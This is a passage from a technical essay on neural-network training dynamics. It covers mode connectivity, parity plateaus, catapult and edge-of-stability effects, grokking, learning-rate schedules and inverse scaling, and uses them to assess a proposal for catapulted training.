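θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

Here t runs from 0 at the first network to 1 at the second. Gradient descent adjusts ψ to lower the average loss along the curve.

An example with two weights shows why bending the path helps. Let the loss be (x² + y² − 1)², so that every point on the circle of radius 1 is a perfect solution. The straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) passes through the centre, where the loss is 1. A quadratic Bézier curve with control point ψ = (0, 2) goes around the centre, and its loss never exceeds 0.0625. If x were the only weight, every path from −1 to 1 would have to pass through 0, where the loss is 1.

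*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) reports that the search could still connect two networks trained with different batch sizes, optimizers or starting weights. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that "local optima" is a misnomer for solutions connected in this way.

That conclusion is probably too general. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports that one earlier method had worked only for networks with similar weights, and that another did not reliably connect independent runs. It introduces an algorithm that finds low-loss paths more consistently. A failed search does not prove that no path exists, so later methods could still find paths that earlier ones missed.

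Whether a path counts as "low loss" also depends on a threshold, which *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) includes in its definition. Under a threshold of 0.5, two networks that each have a loss of 0.1 count as connected even if the loss on the path between them rises to 0.3. Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it could not follow that path from either end.

### When the straight line crosses a barrier

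A straight line between two networks is a stricter test. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the usual measure of the barrier between networks a and b:

barrier = the largest value, for λ from 0 to 1, of L(λa + (1 − λ)b) − [λL(a) + (1 − λ)L(b)]

L is the loss, and λ is the share of network a in the mixture. If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.3.

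Much of this barrier can come from the order of the neurons. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons with input weights 1 and −1. For any input x, it outputs the absolute value of x. A second network with input weights −1 and 1 does the same. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders, so two independent runs will almost never use the same one.

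In 2022, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barriers would disappear if researchers first put the neurons of the two networks in matching order. According to *BUMP* (2026), Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of methods called Git Re-Basin, but only for networks with a particular kind of normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Others have since relaxed the normalization requirement. Wide enough networks may not even need reordering, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* finds that averages of two networks steadily improve as the networks get wider and eventually match the originals.

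Transformers have more ways to change their weights without changing their outputs. For example, one can rotate the internal signals that pass from layer to layer if one also adjusts every layer that reads or writes them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, 2025) used such changes to find the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes the general pattern that a straight path between the raw weights usually crosses a barrier, but aligning the models first often removes it.

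Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended this to much larger models. They adjusted both networks without changing the outputs of either, to lower the loss along the line between them. The barrier nearly vanished for language models with 160 million weights, but small barriers remained for models with billions. The image model ViT-L kept its accuracy above 69 percent on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, along the whole line.

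The low-loss line leads to a rearranged copy of the second network rather than the original. This doesn't matter for a search for intelligence, because the copy behaves identically.

### The solution that nobody has found

A more serious limitation of all these paths is that researchers construct them between networks they have already trained. A landscape could have a long circular trench where the loss is 0.5 and, beyond a high ridge, a hole where the loss is 0. If every training run ended in the trench, researchers would find low-loss paths between all their networks without learning anything about the hole. The fact that known solutions form one connected region is therefore weak evidence against Branwen's claim that a much better solution lies far from where training normally ends.

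A path between a trained network and one found by a different kind of search would be more informative. Kumar and colleagues' evolved and trained skull networks would be a good pair to test, though researchers would first have to convert them to the same architecture. A low-loss path between them would show that a tidy network and a fractured one need not be separated by a hill in the loss, although the gradient might still not lead along that path.

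A stronger theorem holds for some simplified networks, and it also covers solutions nobody has found. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* cites a proof by Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna that, for any loss c, the weights with a loss of c or less form one connected region. So from any starting point, there is a path to the best solution along which the loss never rises above its starting value. This rules out the kind of trap in the one-weight example, where the network's loss had to rise from 4 to 5.

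The theorem applies to deep networks without nonlinear steps and to extremely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Current language models use neither kind of network. Even where the theorem holds, the path may be flat for a long way, and gradient descent needs a slope to make progress.

### Three hidden bits

In a learning problem called sparse parity, the slope of the landscape can give almost no indication of which way to move. Each input is a list of n numbers, all randomly 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them. The network is not told which k. If n is 50 and k is 3, there are 19,600 possible combinations.

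Knowing two of the three values doesn't help predict the answer. The third is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the product of the first two matches the correct answer half the time. If a model predicts c times that partial product, its average squared error is 1 + c², which is worse than the error of 1 it gets by always predicting 0.

The situation changes if the target includes the partial products, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The table gives the average squared error of the best prediction at each stage.

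| Hidden numbers identified | Target x₁x₂x₃ | Target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a plateau that changes abruptly at the end, much like the fitness landscape of Hinton and Nowlan's organisms before they could learn. The right-hand column changes in steps. Both targets depend on the same three numbers, and a network that can represent one can easily represent the other.

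Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same five-layer network on two such targets, using 30 inputs of which 10 mattered. The network learned the ten-step staircase almost perfectly but never did better than chance on the product of all 10 relevant inputs. Measurements during training showed that it learned the staircase in order, starting with x₁ and using each product to find the next. The evolving programs in Avida likewise depended on rewards for simpler functions.

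The proof that accompanies the experiment is narrower. It covers an unusual network that squares its signals, has sparse, random connections, and is trained one layer at a time.

### Progress that the loss does not show

The plateau for a plain parity is not perfectly flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on small parity problems, with up to 30 inputs and four that mattered. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps for every main combination of settings. The error typically stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then suddenly fell.

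The networks probably did not find the answer by random search. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but in a million short experiments Barak and colleagues never saw training finish much earlier than usual. The waiting time also depended mostly on the starting weights, not on which examples the networks saw.

The first step of training already gives some information about which inputs matter. In one example, a single ReLU neuron has five inputs, all its weights are set to 1, and the correct answer is x₁x₂. The neuron is active only when most of its inputs are 1, which links the inputs slightly to one another. Under the simple loss that Barak and colleagues use for this case, the average first step raises the weights of x₁ and x₂ by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate.

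The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant ones. With four relevant inputs out of 101, the difference is on the order of one thousandth, and a network needs on the order of a million examples to detect it above the noise.

To see how a weak trace becomes a sudden success, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealized network that divides its inputs into k groups, forms a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums. Exactly one input in each group matters. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights follow

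v = 1 / (1 − t)

where t is the share of the total training time that has passed. Each relevant weight grows faster as the others grow. The irrelevant weights stay at 1 and act as noise. Applying these equations to groups of 10,000 inputs gives the following course.

| Share of training time | Relevant weights | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 97% | 33 | 49% |
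| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 7% |

The weights improve throughout, so the network never crosses a valley, but someone looking only at its answers would see no progress for most of the run. This partly supports Branwen's complaint that engineers may abandon a method shortly before it works. But it doesn't help researchers decide which stagnant runs to continue unless they know what to measure inside the network. For parities, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any single weight since the start of training reveals the progress and distinguishes a network that is learning from one that trains on noise. They got the idea for this measure from their analysis of parities, so it may not work for other tasks.

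Hidden progress does not make hard parities easy. Training time grew roughly as n, the number of inputs, raised to a power proportional to k, and the power increased at larger n. If the power is 3, doubling the number of inputs makes training 8 times longer, and if it is 10, about 1,000 times longer. Theory suggests that gradient descent on noisy measurements cannot do fundamentally better, whatever the network's design, so a plateau can block training as effectively as a hill.

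### How large a step the network has to take

Most targets lie somewhere between a complete staircase and a bare product. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difference by a target's leap, the largest number of new inputs that the network has to discover at once if it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows with the number of inputs, d, as

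d^(leap − 1), or d if the leap is 1

ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 inputs, a product of six numbers would take on the order of 10 billion steps. If the target also contained the product of the first three, the leap would fall from 6 to 3, and 10,000 steps would be enough. One intermediate reward makes the task a million times easier.

In one experiment by Abbe and colleagues, a network with 300 neurons learned a target with four terms, which involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The error fell in four steps with long plateaus between them, as the network moved from one saddle to the next. They proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks, certain targets, inputs drawn from bell curves and a modified form of SGD.

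*A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) describes such staircases with simpler mathematics. It replaces the network with a handful of changing quantities, and the resulting equations roughly predict when each drop in loss will occur. The equations also show why plateaus depend on where training starts. If the relevant starting weight is ten times smaller, a target that squares an input takes about ten times as long to learn, whereas a linear target takes only a fixed amount longer. The paper does not derive the equations rigorously, and their predictions get worse when individual neurons specialize, as they often do in practice.

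The training method can also affect how long a plateau lasts, at least on small problems. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tested a modified form of gradient descent on parities with two to four relevant inputs. Ordinary SGD went through a long plateau in test error before it generalized, a case of grokking, while the modified method usually generalized after a few passes through the data with the same network.

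### Does language contain staircases?

Whether these results apply to language models depends on how often partial understanding helps a model predict human text. The earlier addition example was a staircase, since every correct digit lowered the loss. A long calculation with only its final answer written down is closer to a parity, because getting nine of ten steps right may not improve the model's prediction of the answer at all.

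Text that includes the intermediate results is easier to learn from. If the training examples for a ten-number parity show each partial product, the network only has to multiply the previous product by one more number to predict the next, and each correct prediction lowers the loss. People write out their working in textbooks, proofs and program code, so human text probably contains many intermediate steps of this kind, but mostly for skills that people already know how to explain.

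Barak and colleagues leave open to what extent tasks in natural language or programming involve parity-like searches. Even in a landscape without valleys, a model might fail to learn an ability that no text breaks into steps, because the plateau could be too long to cross in any affordable training run. Developers could shorten the plateau by adding examples of the intermediate stages or rewards for reaching them, but only if they knew what those stages were.

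## Training runs that get worse before they get better

With small enough steps, gradient descent on a full training set never raises the loss. Real training runs take larger steps and usually use only a sample of the data for each one, so their loss often rises for a while, and some methods raise it deliberately. If such a run ends with a better network, the network may have crossed a barrier during the rise, or the larger steps may just have moved it faster along a route that had no barrier. In other cases the training loss doesn't rise, and only the error on unseen data is high.

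| Effect | Training loss | Error on unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| Catapult | Shoots up early in the run, then falls | Often lower at the end than with a small learning rate |
| Edge of stability | Goes up and down while falling overall | No established effect |
| Grokking | Near zero long before the change | Stays high, then drops late |
| Double descent during training | Keeps falling | Falls, rises and falls again |
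| High learning rate with a late decay | Stays high, then drops | Stays high, then drops |

### Overshooting on a curve

Take a network with one weight, x, and a loss of ½cx², which is lowest at x = 0. The number c is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. With a learning rate of α, each step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − αc) · x

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a curvature of 20 as an example. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step takes the weight past the minimum to a point 0.8 times as far away on the other side, and the loss falls by 36 percent. At a learning rate of 0.11, the weight lands 1.2 times as far away on the other side, and the loss grows by 44 percent. The loss starts to grow when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, which is 0.1 here.

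On this curve the loss would keep growing forever, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a network with more weights, the curvature changes as the weights move. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out the consequences for a network simple enough to solve. It multiplies its weights together in n pairs, adds up the products and divides by √n to get its output, f. The correct output is 0, and the loss is ½f². The curvature, c, is the sum of the squares of all the weights divided by n, so it is low when the weights are small. Each step then gives

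new f = (1 − αc + α²f²/n) · f

new c = c − (αf²/n) · (4 − αc)

The first equation is the one-weight rule with a small extra term. In the second, the curvature falls whenever αc is less than 4, and it falls faster when the output is far from correct. Overshooting makes the output worse, which lowers the curvature faster, and once the curvature is below 2/α the loss can shrink again. The table applies these equations to a network with 100 pairs of weights, a learning rate of 1, a starting output of 1 and a starting curvature of 3.

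| Step | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

This rise and subsequent fall in the loss is the catapult. At half the learning rate, the loss would have fallen smoothly towards zero and the curvature would have stayed near 3. Both runs approach the lowest possible loss, so the rise was not necessary for reaching it, but the catapult led to a much flatter minimum.

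Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same pattern in deeper networks that they trained to classify images. The loss rose and recovered in fewer than 10 steps. The networks that did best on unseen images always had a learning rate in the catapult range when every run had the same number of steps. That comparison favours high rates, because a low rate changes the weights less per step, so the researchers also gave low-rate runs proportionally more steps. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, then did equally well at low and high rates, and the flatness of its minimum had no relation to its accuracy. Another design, a Wide ResNet, still did best at a high rate. The catapult can therefore help a network generalize, but some of its apparent advantage comes from faster training.

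These experiments used squared error, which is not how developers train language models. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the theory to a loss for yes-or-no classification, but only for networks without nonlinear steps. Branwen's proposal also needs something similar to the catapult to move a network that has already memorized its data, but the catapult in these studies happens at the start of training, when the weights are still nearly random.

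### The edge of stability

The threshold of 2/α also matters later in training. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set and tracked their sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. Sharpness tends to rise as a network learns. In one image classifier trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

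With larger steps, the sharpness rises only until it reaches about 2/α, then hovers there. In a small network with a learning rate α of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 and the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings were too small to matter at first, but about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling unevenly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, reproduced this behaviour in a simple function and explained why training ends with a sharpness just under the threshold.

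The spikes are real rises in training loss, but they don't show that the network had to get worse before it could improve. One of the networks in the study by Cohen and colleagues also trained without spikes at a lower learning rate, though it needed 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that lower sharpness helps a network generalize, and they report that sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value under stochastic gradient descent.

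### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on arithmetic tables, such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For division, they hid half of the table. The network answered almost all of the training examples correctly within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do equally well on the hidden half. Power's team called this late improvement grokking.

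Neel Nanda and colleagues later analyzed a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. It had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add two numbers by combining rotations, like adding hours on a clock face. The circuits for this method grew gradually while the network was still failing on examples it hadn't been trained on. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when the network lost the weights that stored memorized answers.

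Both experiments used weight decay, which penalizes large weights by shrinking all the weights a little at every step. This can move a network from memorization to a rule without any rise in the score. As an invented example, suppose the memorized answers need weights with a total penalty of 3, while the rule needs only 1. If the penalties add up in proportion, a network that relies half on each has a penalty of 2, and it still answers every training example correctly. The penalty therefore falls from 3 to 2 to 1 as the network shifts to the rule. On hidden examples, the memorized part adds noise until it fades, so the network looks unsuccessful for most of the way.

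Training error is already near zero before grokking begins, so grokking is a delay in generalization, not a valley in the training loss. It resembles the parity networks, whose weights improved long before their accuracy did.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* offers a different explanation: the memorizing solution becomes too narrow to hold the network, which then drifts out or is thrown out. Evidence from inside the network trained on modular addition fits gradual growth better. If that is typical, a long run with suitable weight decay could be enough, and the catapulting in Branwen's recipe might be unnecessary. But modular addition may not be typical, because one short rule covers every entry in its table, and ordinary text has no such rule.

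### Error that falls, rises and falls again

A network's error on unseen data can also fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. *Double descent in human learning* (2023), a blog post, explains that it can happen as a model gets more weights, more data or more training time. Only the last happens within a single run. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported this kind in image classifiers, most clearly when they had deliberately mislabelled some of the training images.

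The usual explanation is easiest to follow by comparing models of different sizes. A model just large enough to fit its training data has very few ways to do so, and its predictions may swing wildly between the examples. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to pick one with small weights, which is usually smoother. Similarly, a network in a long training run may first fit the mislabelled examples in a way that distorts its other predictions, then find a smoother fit.

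Here too, training loss can fall throughout the run, so gradient descent never has to increase it. But early stopping could end the run when validation error first rises. Stopping then is often right, because the error may never fall below its earlier minimum.

Children's mistakes can follow a similar curve. A child who says "went" may switch to "goed" after learning the rule for regular verbs, then return to "went". The blog post compares this to a model that gets worse as it sees more data, but notes that children usually get worse only at particular tasks. It also refers to research in which networks temporarily got worse at some tasks without double descent.

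### Why a late decay lowers the loss

Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. One common schedule lowers it along a cosine curve over the whole run. Another keeps it high for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. With the second schedule, the loss stays higher than in a cosine run for a long time and then drops sharply, often to a lower final value than the cosine run reaches.

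*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop in loss by describing the loss landscape as a river valley. Height represents loss, so lower ground is better, unlike in a fitness valley. The walls are steep, and the river at the bottom slopes gently down towards better solutions. Because each step uses only a sample of the data, the network bounces from wall to wall. A high learning rate makes it bounce higher but also moves it downstream faster. The loss reflects that progress only once a lower rate lets the network settle near the river.

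In an invented example, a learning rate of 1 lowers the loss along the river by 0.0001 per step, but bouncing adds 0.5 to the loss. A rate of 0.1 makes only a tenth of the progress per step, but bouncing adds only about 0.03.

| | Loss at the river | Added by bouncing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, at the river | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Low rate after 4,000 steps | 1.96 | 0.03 | 1.99 |
| High rate after 4,000 steps | 1.60 | 0.50 | 2.10 |
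| The high-rate run after 50 more steps at the low rate | 1.60 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

After 4,000 steps, the run with the high learning rate has a higher loss than it started with and looks worse than the other run. Fifty steps later, its loss is far lower than the other run's. It never crossed a barrier between two solutions, because the river, the path along the valley floor, sloped downhill throughout. A run with tiny, noise-free steps would follow the same path more slowly.

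Wen and colleagues tested the river-valley picture by measuring the loss along straight lines between saved versions of a language model. The loss dipped in the middle between two versions from the high-rate period, as it would between points on opposite walls of a valley, and fell steadily between two versions from the decay period. Their theory simplifies by assuming a single river, but these measurements match its predictions.

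They also tested a schedule closer to Branwen's cycles, which raises the learning rate again after each decay and continues from the same weights. In models with 100 million to 1.2 billion weights, the results after 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were about as good as those of separate cosine runs, each tuned for one of those lengths, and better than those of repeated cosine cycles. Raising the rate repeatedly did no lasting harm and took less computation than separate runs, but it did not find a clearly better solution than a well-tuned ordinary run did.

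This work also qualifies Branwen's complaint about impatience. Engineers put up with a disappointing loss for most of a run when they have good reason to expect it to drop at the end. They can test that expectation with little compute by training a copy of the network briefly at a lower learning rate.

### Large models trained repeatedly on little text

The supply of good text grows much more slowly than computing power, so researchers have begun to train large models repeatedly on small collections of it. Their best methods, like Branwen's recipe, rely on strong regularization (any pressure against overfitting, such as weight decay).

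In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, the loss on unseen text rose after too many epochs (passes through the data), and the 1.4-billion-weight model did worse than one with 600 million. When the researchers tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together, the loss fell with every increase in size. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. The largest model had done worse because of poor settings, so its result isn't evidence of a development gap.

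They then built an ensemble by training several models independently and combining their predictions. The estimates below are for 200 million tokens. The last two are limits the researchers extrapolated for ever larger models or ensembles.

| Training method | Estimated best loss on unseen text |
|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 |
| Tuned regularization | 3.43 |
| Tuned regularization and ensembles | 3.17 |

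They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the bottom row. It would need 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they actually built, which had five models of 1.4 billion weights each.

One of their results supports the suspicion that ordinary training misses better solutions. The best model with 300 million weights that they trained directly had a loss of 3.57. They then had an ensemble of eight such models generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens of human text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, which is lower than the estimated limit for a single model of any size under tuned regularization. A network of that size could therefore have better weights than direct training had found, without any more human text. But gradient descent reached those weights without a catapult,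 once the training examples changed.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) goes further: it limits training data to 100 million tokens but sets no limit on computing time. In March 2026 an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, or 18 billion in total, matched a standard language model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

### The nearest test of the proposal

A project from the same laboratory, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, June 2026), added cycles to the training of a 1.8-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens. In each two-epoch cycle, the researchers lowered the learning rate from its peak to 8 percent of the peak, saved a copy of the network, added random noise to the weights and restarted at the high rate. After the first few cycles, they also trained each new copy on the predictions of the one before it. The main experiment ran two series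 of 64 cycles each and combined the 128 saved copies, counting the most useful ones more heavily.

| Method | Total epochs | Loss on unseen text | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, combined | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 times |
| Cycles, combined | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 times |
| Cycles, combined, longer version | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

The gains in the last column are relative to nanochat, a simpler single-model baseline. Most of the improvement was thus present before the researchers introduced cycles. However, the cyclical method needed only about 56 epochs to match the eight separate models at 256. Most of the figures come from a single run of each method, although repeated runs during development differed by only about 0.001 in loss. Average accuracy on three tests of simple science and everyday reasoning rose from 64.4 to 65.7 percent at 256 epochs, a small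 difference given the standard error of 1.0 to 1.3 points on the individual tests.

These gains come from combining networks, not from one network finding a better solution. Combining helps when networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and a second network does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 1.20, but averaging their predictions gives 0.5 both times, for a loss of 0.69. Mandal and colleagues also found that only two of the eight most useful copies were among the eight that scored best individually. Selecting copies by their own scores would therefore have discarded useful ones, much as selecting agents by their own scores can discard a good ancestor.

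The finding most relevant to Branwen's proposal is that very long series of cycles produced worse individual networks, which drifted away from good minima. He expects each cycle to build on the last. This is weak evidence against him, though, because the model had fewer than 2 billion weights and he thinks at least 10 trillion are needed. The researchers also did not test it on unusually hard arithmetic or on adversarial examples, where he expects the difference to show.

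None of these projects tried the full proposal. Branwen cites Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun project as consistent with his recipe, since both favour large models and heavy regularization. Their results support those two parts of it, but they are not evidence for the catapult, because Kim and colleagues used an ordinary cosine schedule and the tenfold gain in March came from an ensemble.

### What would count against it

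Kim and colleagues' results imply a prediction that a much larger model could test. Their fit for single models with tuned regularization is

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of weights in billions. It gives a loss of about 3.47 for 1.4 billion weights and 3.43 for 10 trillion. If the curve held, making the model 7,000 times larger would lower the loss by only 0.04. Branwen's proposal needs a catapulted model to do something this curve doesn't show. A loss far below 3.43 on the same data would be striking evidence for him, while a loss close to the curve would suggest that size and cycles had added little. The fit rests on just four sizes, however, and an average loss could hide a large improvement on rare, difficult problems.

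Branwen's test would take less compute. It compares how fast small ordinary and catapulted models improve on hard problems as they grow. The ordinary models would need to be tuned as carefully as the catapulted ones, since poor settings alone made larger models look worse in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should also score single networks, because combining networks improves results by itself.

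If the catapulted models showed no advantage, researchers could use what is known about grokking to check whether the runs had stopped too soon. In the modular addition network, the circuits for the general method were growing well before the answers improved. If researchers found nothing similar growing inside the stagnant models, it would be much harder to argue that those models only needed more time.

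## Abilities that lower scores before they raise them

A language model's loss can fall steadily while the model gets worse at a particular task. Several abilities made models' answers worse while they were weak and helped only once they were stronger. A search that selected models by those answers alone would have dropped the abilities early. Language models acquired them anyway, which raises the question of what kept improving them in the meantime.

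### Written reasoning in small models

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave language models a few solved examples before each question. In one version, the examples gave only the answers. In the other, they also showed the steps, which prompted the model to write out its own steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

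| Model | Weights | Answering at once | Writing out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Every model with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse when it wrote out its steps. The small models wrote fluent steps that did not follow from one another. Larger models made such mistakes less often. When asked how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from 4 feet of wire, the middle-sized PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

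Weak reasoning can score worse than none. Suppose a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, so that writing out the steps gives the right answer with probability p⁴. Suppose also that guessing the answer directly works 10 percent of the time. At p = 0.5, writing out the steps works only 6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. At p = 0.95, it works 81 percent of the time. Even if p improves smoothly, writing out the steps raises the score only once p passes about 0.56.

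The size at which a model starts to benefit from writing out steps depends on the task. Written steps slightly lowered the smallest PaLM's score on GSM8K, but raised its score from 55.1 to 75.2 percent on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. They raised the largest GPT-3's score from 33.8 to 91.7 percent on problems that took several steps, but lowered it from 90.9 to 88.8 percent on problems that took one. The content of the steps mattered too. When the largest LaMDA wrote a row of dots before its answer, or gave its reasoning only afterwards, it did no better than when it answered at once.

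All these models wrote out steps because a prompt led them to. None had been trained to solve such problems step by step, and that training can greatly improve even a small model. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. It solved 42.9 percent of the GSM8K problems after training on worked solutions, compared with 16.5 percent after training on questions and answers alone. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 1.5 billion weights that solved 28.9 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition. By DeepSeek's own figures, the May 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent.

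So the 2022 results show how large a model had to be to learn reasoning from ordinary text well enough for a prompt to elicit it, not the minimum size for useful reasoning. But DeepSeek's small model was trained on solutions that a far larger model wrote, so it did not get past the weak stage on its own either.

No training run had to cross the dip in the table. A model could keep answering directly while the ability was too weak to use. Training on human text improved the ability the whole time, because a model that can follow a worked solution is better at predicting its next line. Feathers have a similar history if they kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal fly.

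### Tasks that larger models do worse

Larger models score worse than smaller ones on some tasks, whether or not the prompt asks for written steps. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, which gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. One winning task asked models to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typing errors, and larger models tended to correct the errors. Another asked them to end a famous quotation with a different word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow", and larger models were more likely to write the usual "fonder".

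McKenzie and colleagues define inverse scaling as a task score getting worse while the training loss improves. They found it across models whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. They awarded none of the larger prizes in their contest because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in practice.

Larger models then reversed many of these trends. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made the curves for those last four U-shaped or flat. On several of the U-shaped tasks, though, the largest PaLM still scored no better than the smallest.

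They suggest, as a speculative hypothesis, that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task" whose answer is wrong for the real one. A question from the contest illustrates this:

> A beagle is not a type of _____? A. dog B. pigeon

A small model cannot handle the format and picks at random. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but does not account for the "not", so it confidently picks A. A large model accounts for the "not" and picks B.

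Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested this explanation on negated questions by separating the two skills. Skill at plain questions grew steadily with scale, while understanding of negation stayed low and then rose quickly. A simple calculation shows how the two combine. Let q be the chance that a model would answer the plain question correctly, and n the chance that it takes the "not" into account. With two options, it answers the negated question correctly if it does both or neither:

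chance of a correct answer = q · n + (1 − q) · (1 − n)

| Model | Plain question (q) | Takes the "not" into account (n) | Negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 34% |
| Fairly large | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Very large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

In this invented example, neither skill ever gets worse. The score falls only because one skill improves before the other. If n had already been 90 percent when q was 70, the medium model would have scored 66 percent, with no dip. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same fall and rise in scores among the hard questions of a standard exam benchmark. It gives the example of a physics question about where heat does *not* flow from, on which small models favoured the answer that would be right without the "not".

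The explanation does not cover every case. TruthfulQA, an older test, contains questions that many people get wrong, such as what to take for a viral infection, where a common wrong answer is antibiotics. If people often write this mistake, a model that predicts their text perfectly will repeat it, so more of the same training may not bring the score back up. Developers have to get the model to produce something other than likely text, for example by training it on human ratings of its answers.

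### The same decline within one training run

A dip in scores between models of different sizes doesn't show how scores change during a single training run. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) studied single runs by testing copies of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights, saved throughout training. The largest model got worse on eight of 12 tasks as it trained, although its general performance stayed high. On five of the tasks, larger models declined faster than smaller ones. On the task of repeating sentences without correcting their errors, the largest model was among the best before it got worse fairly suddenly.

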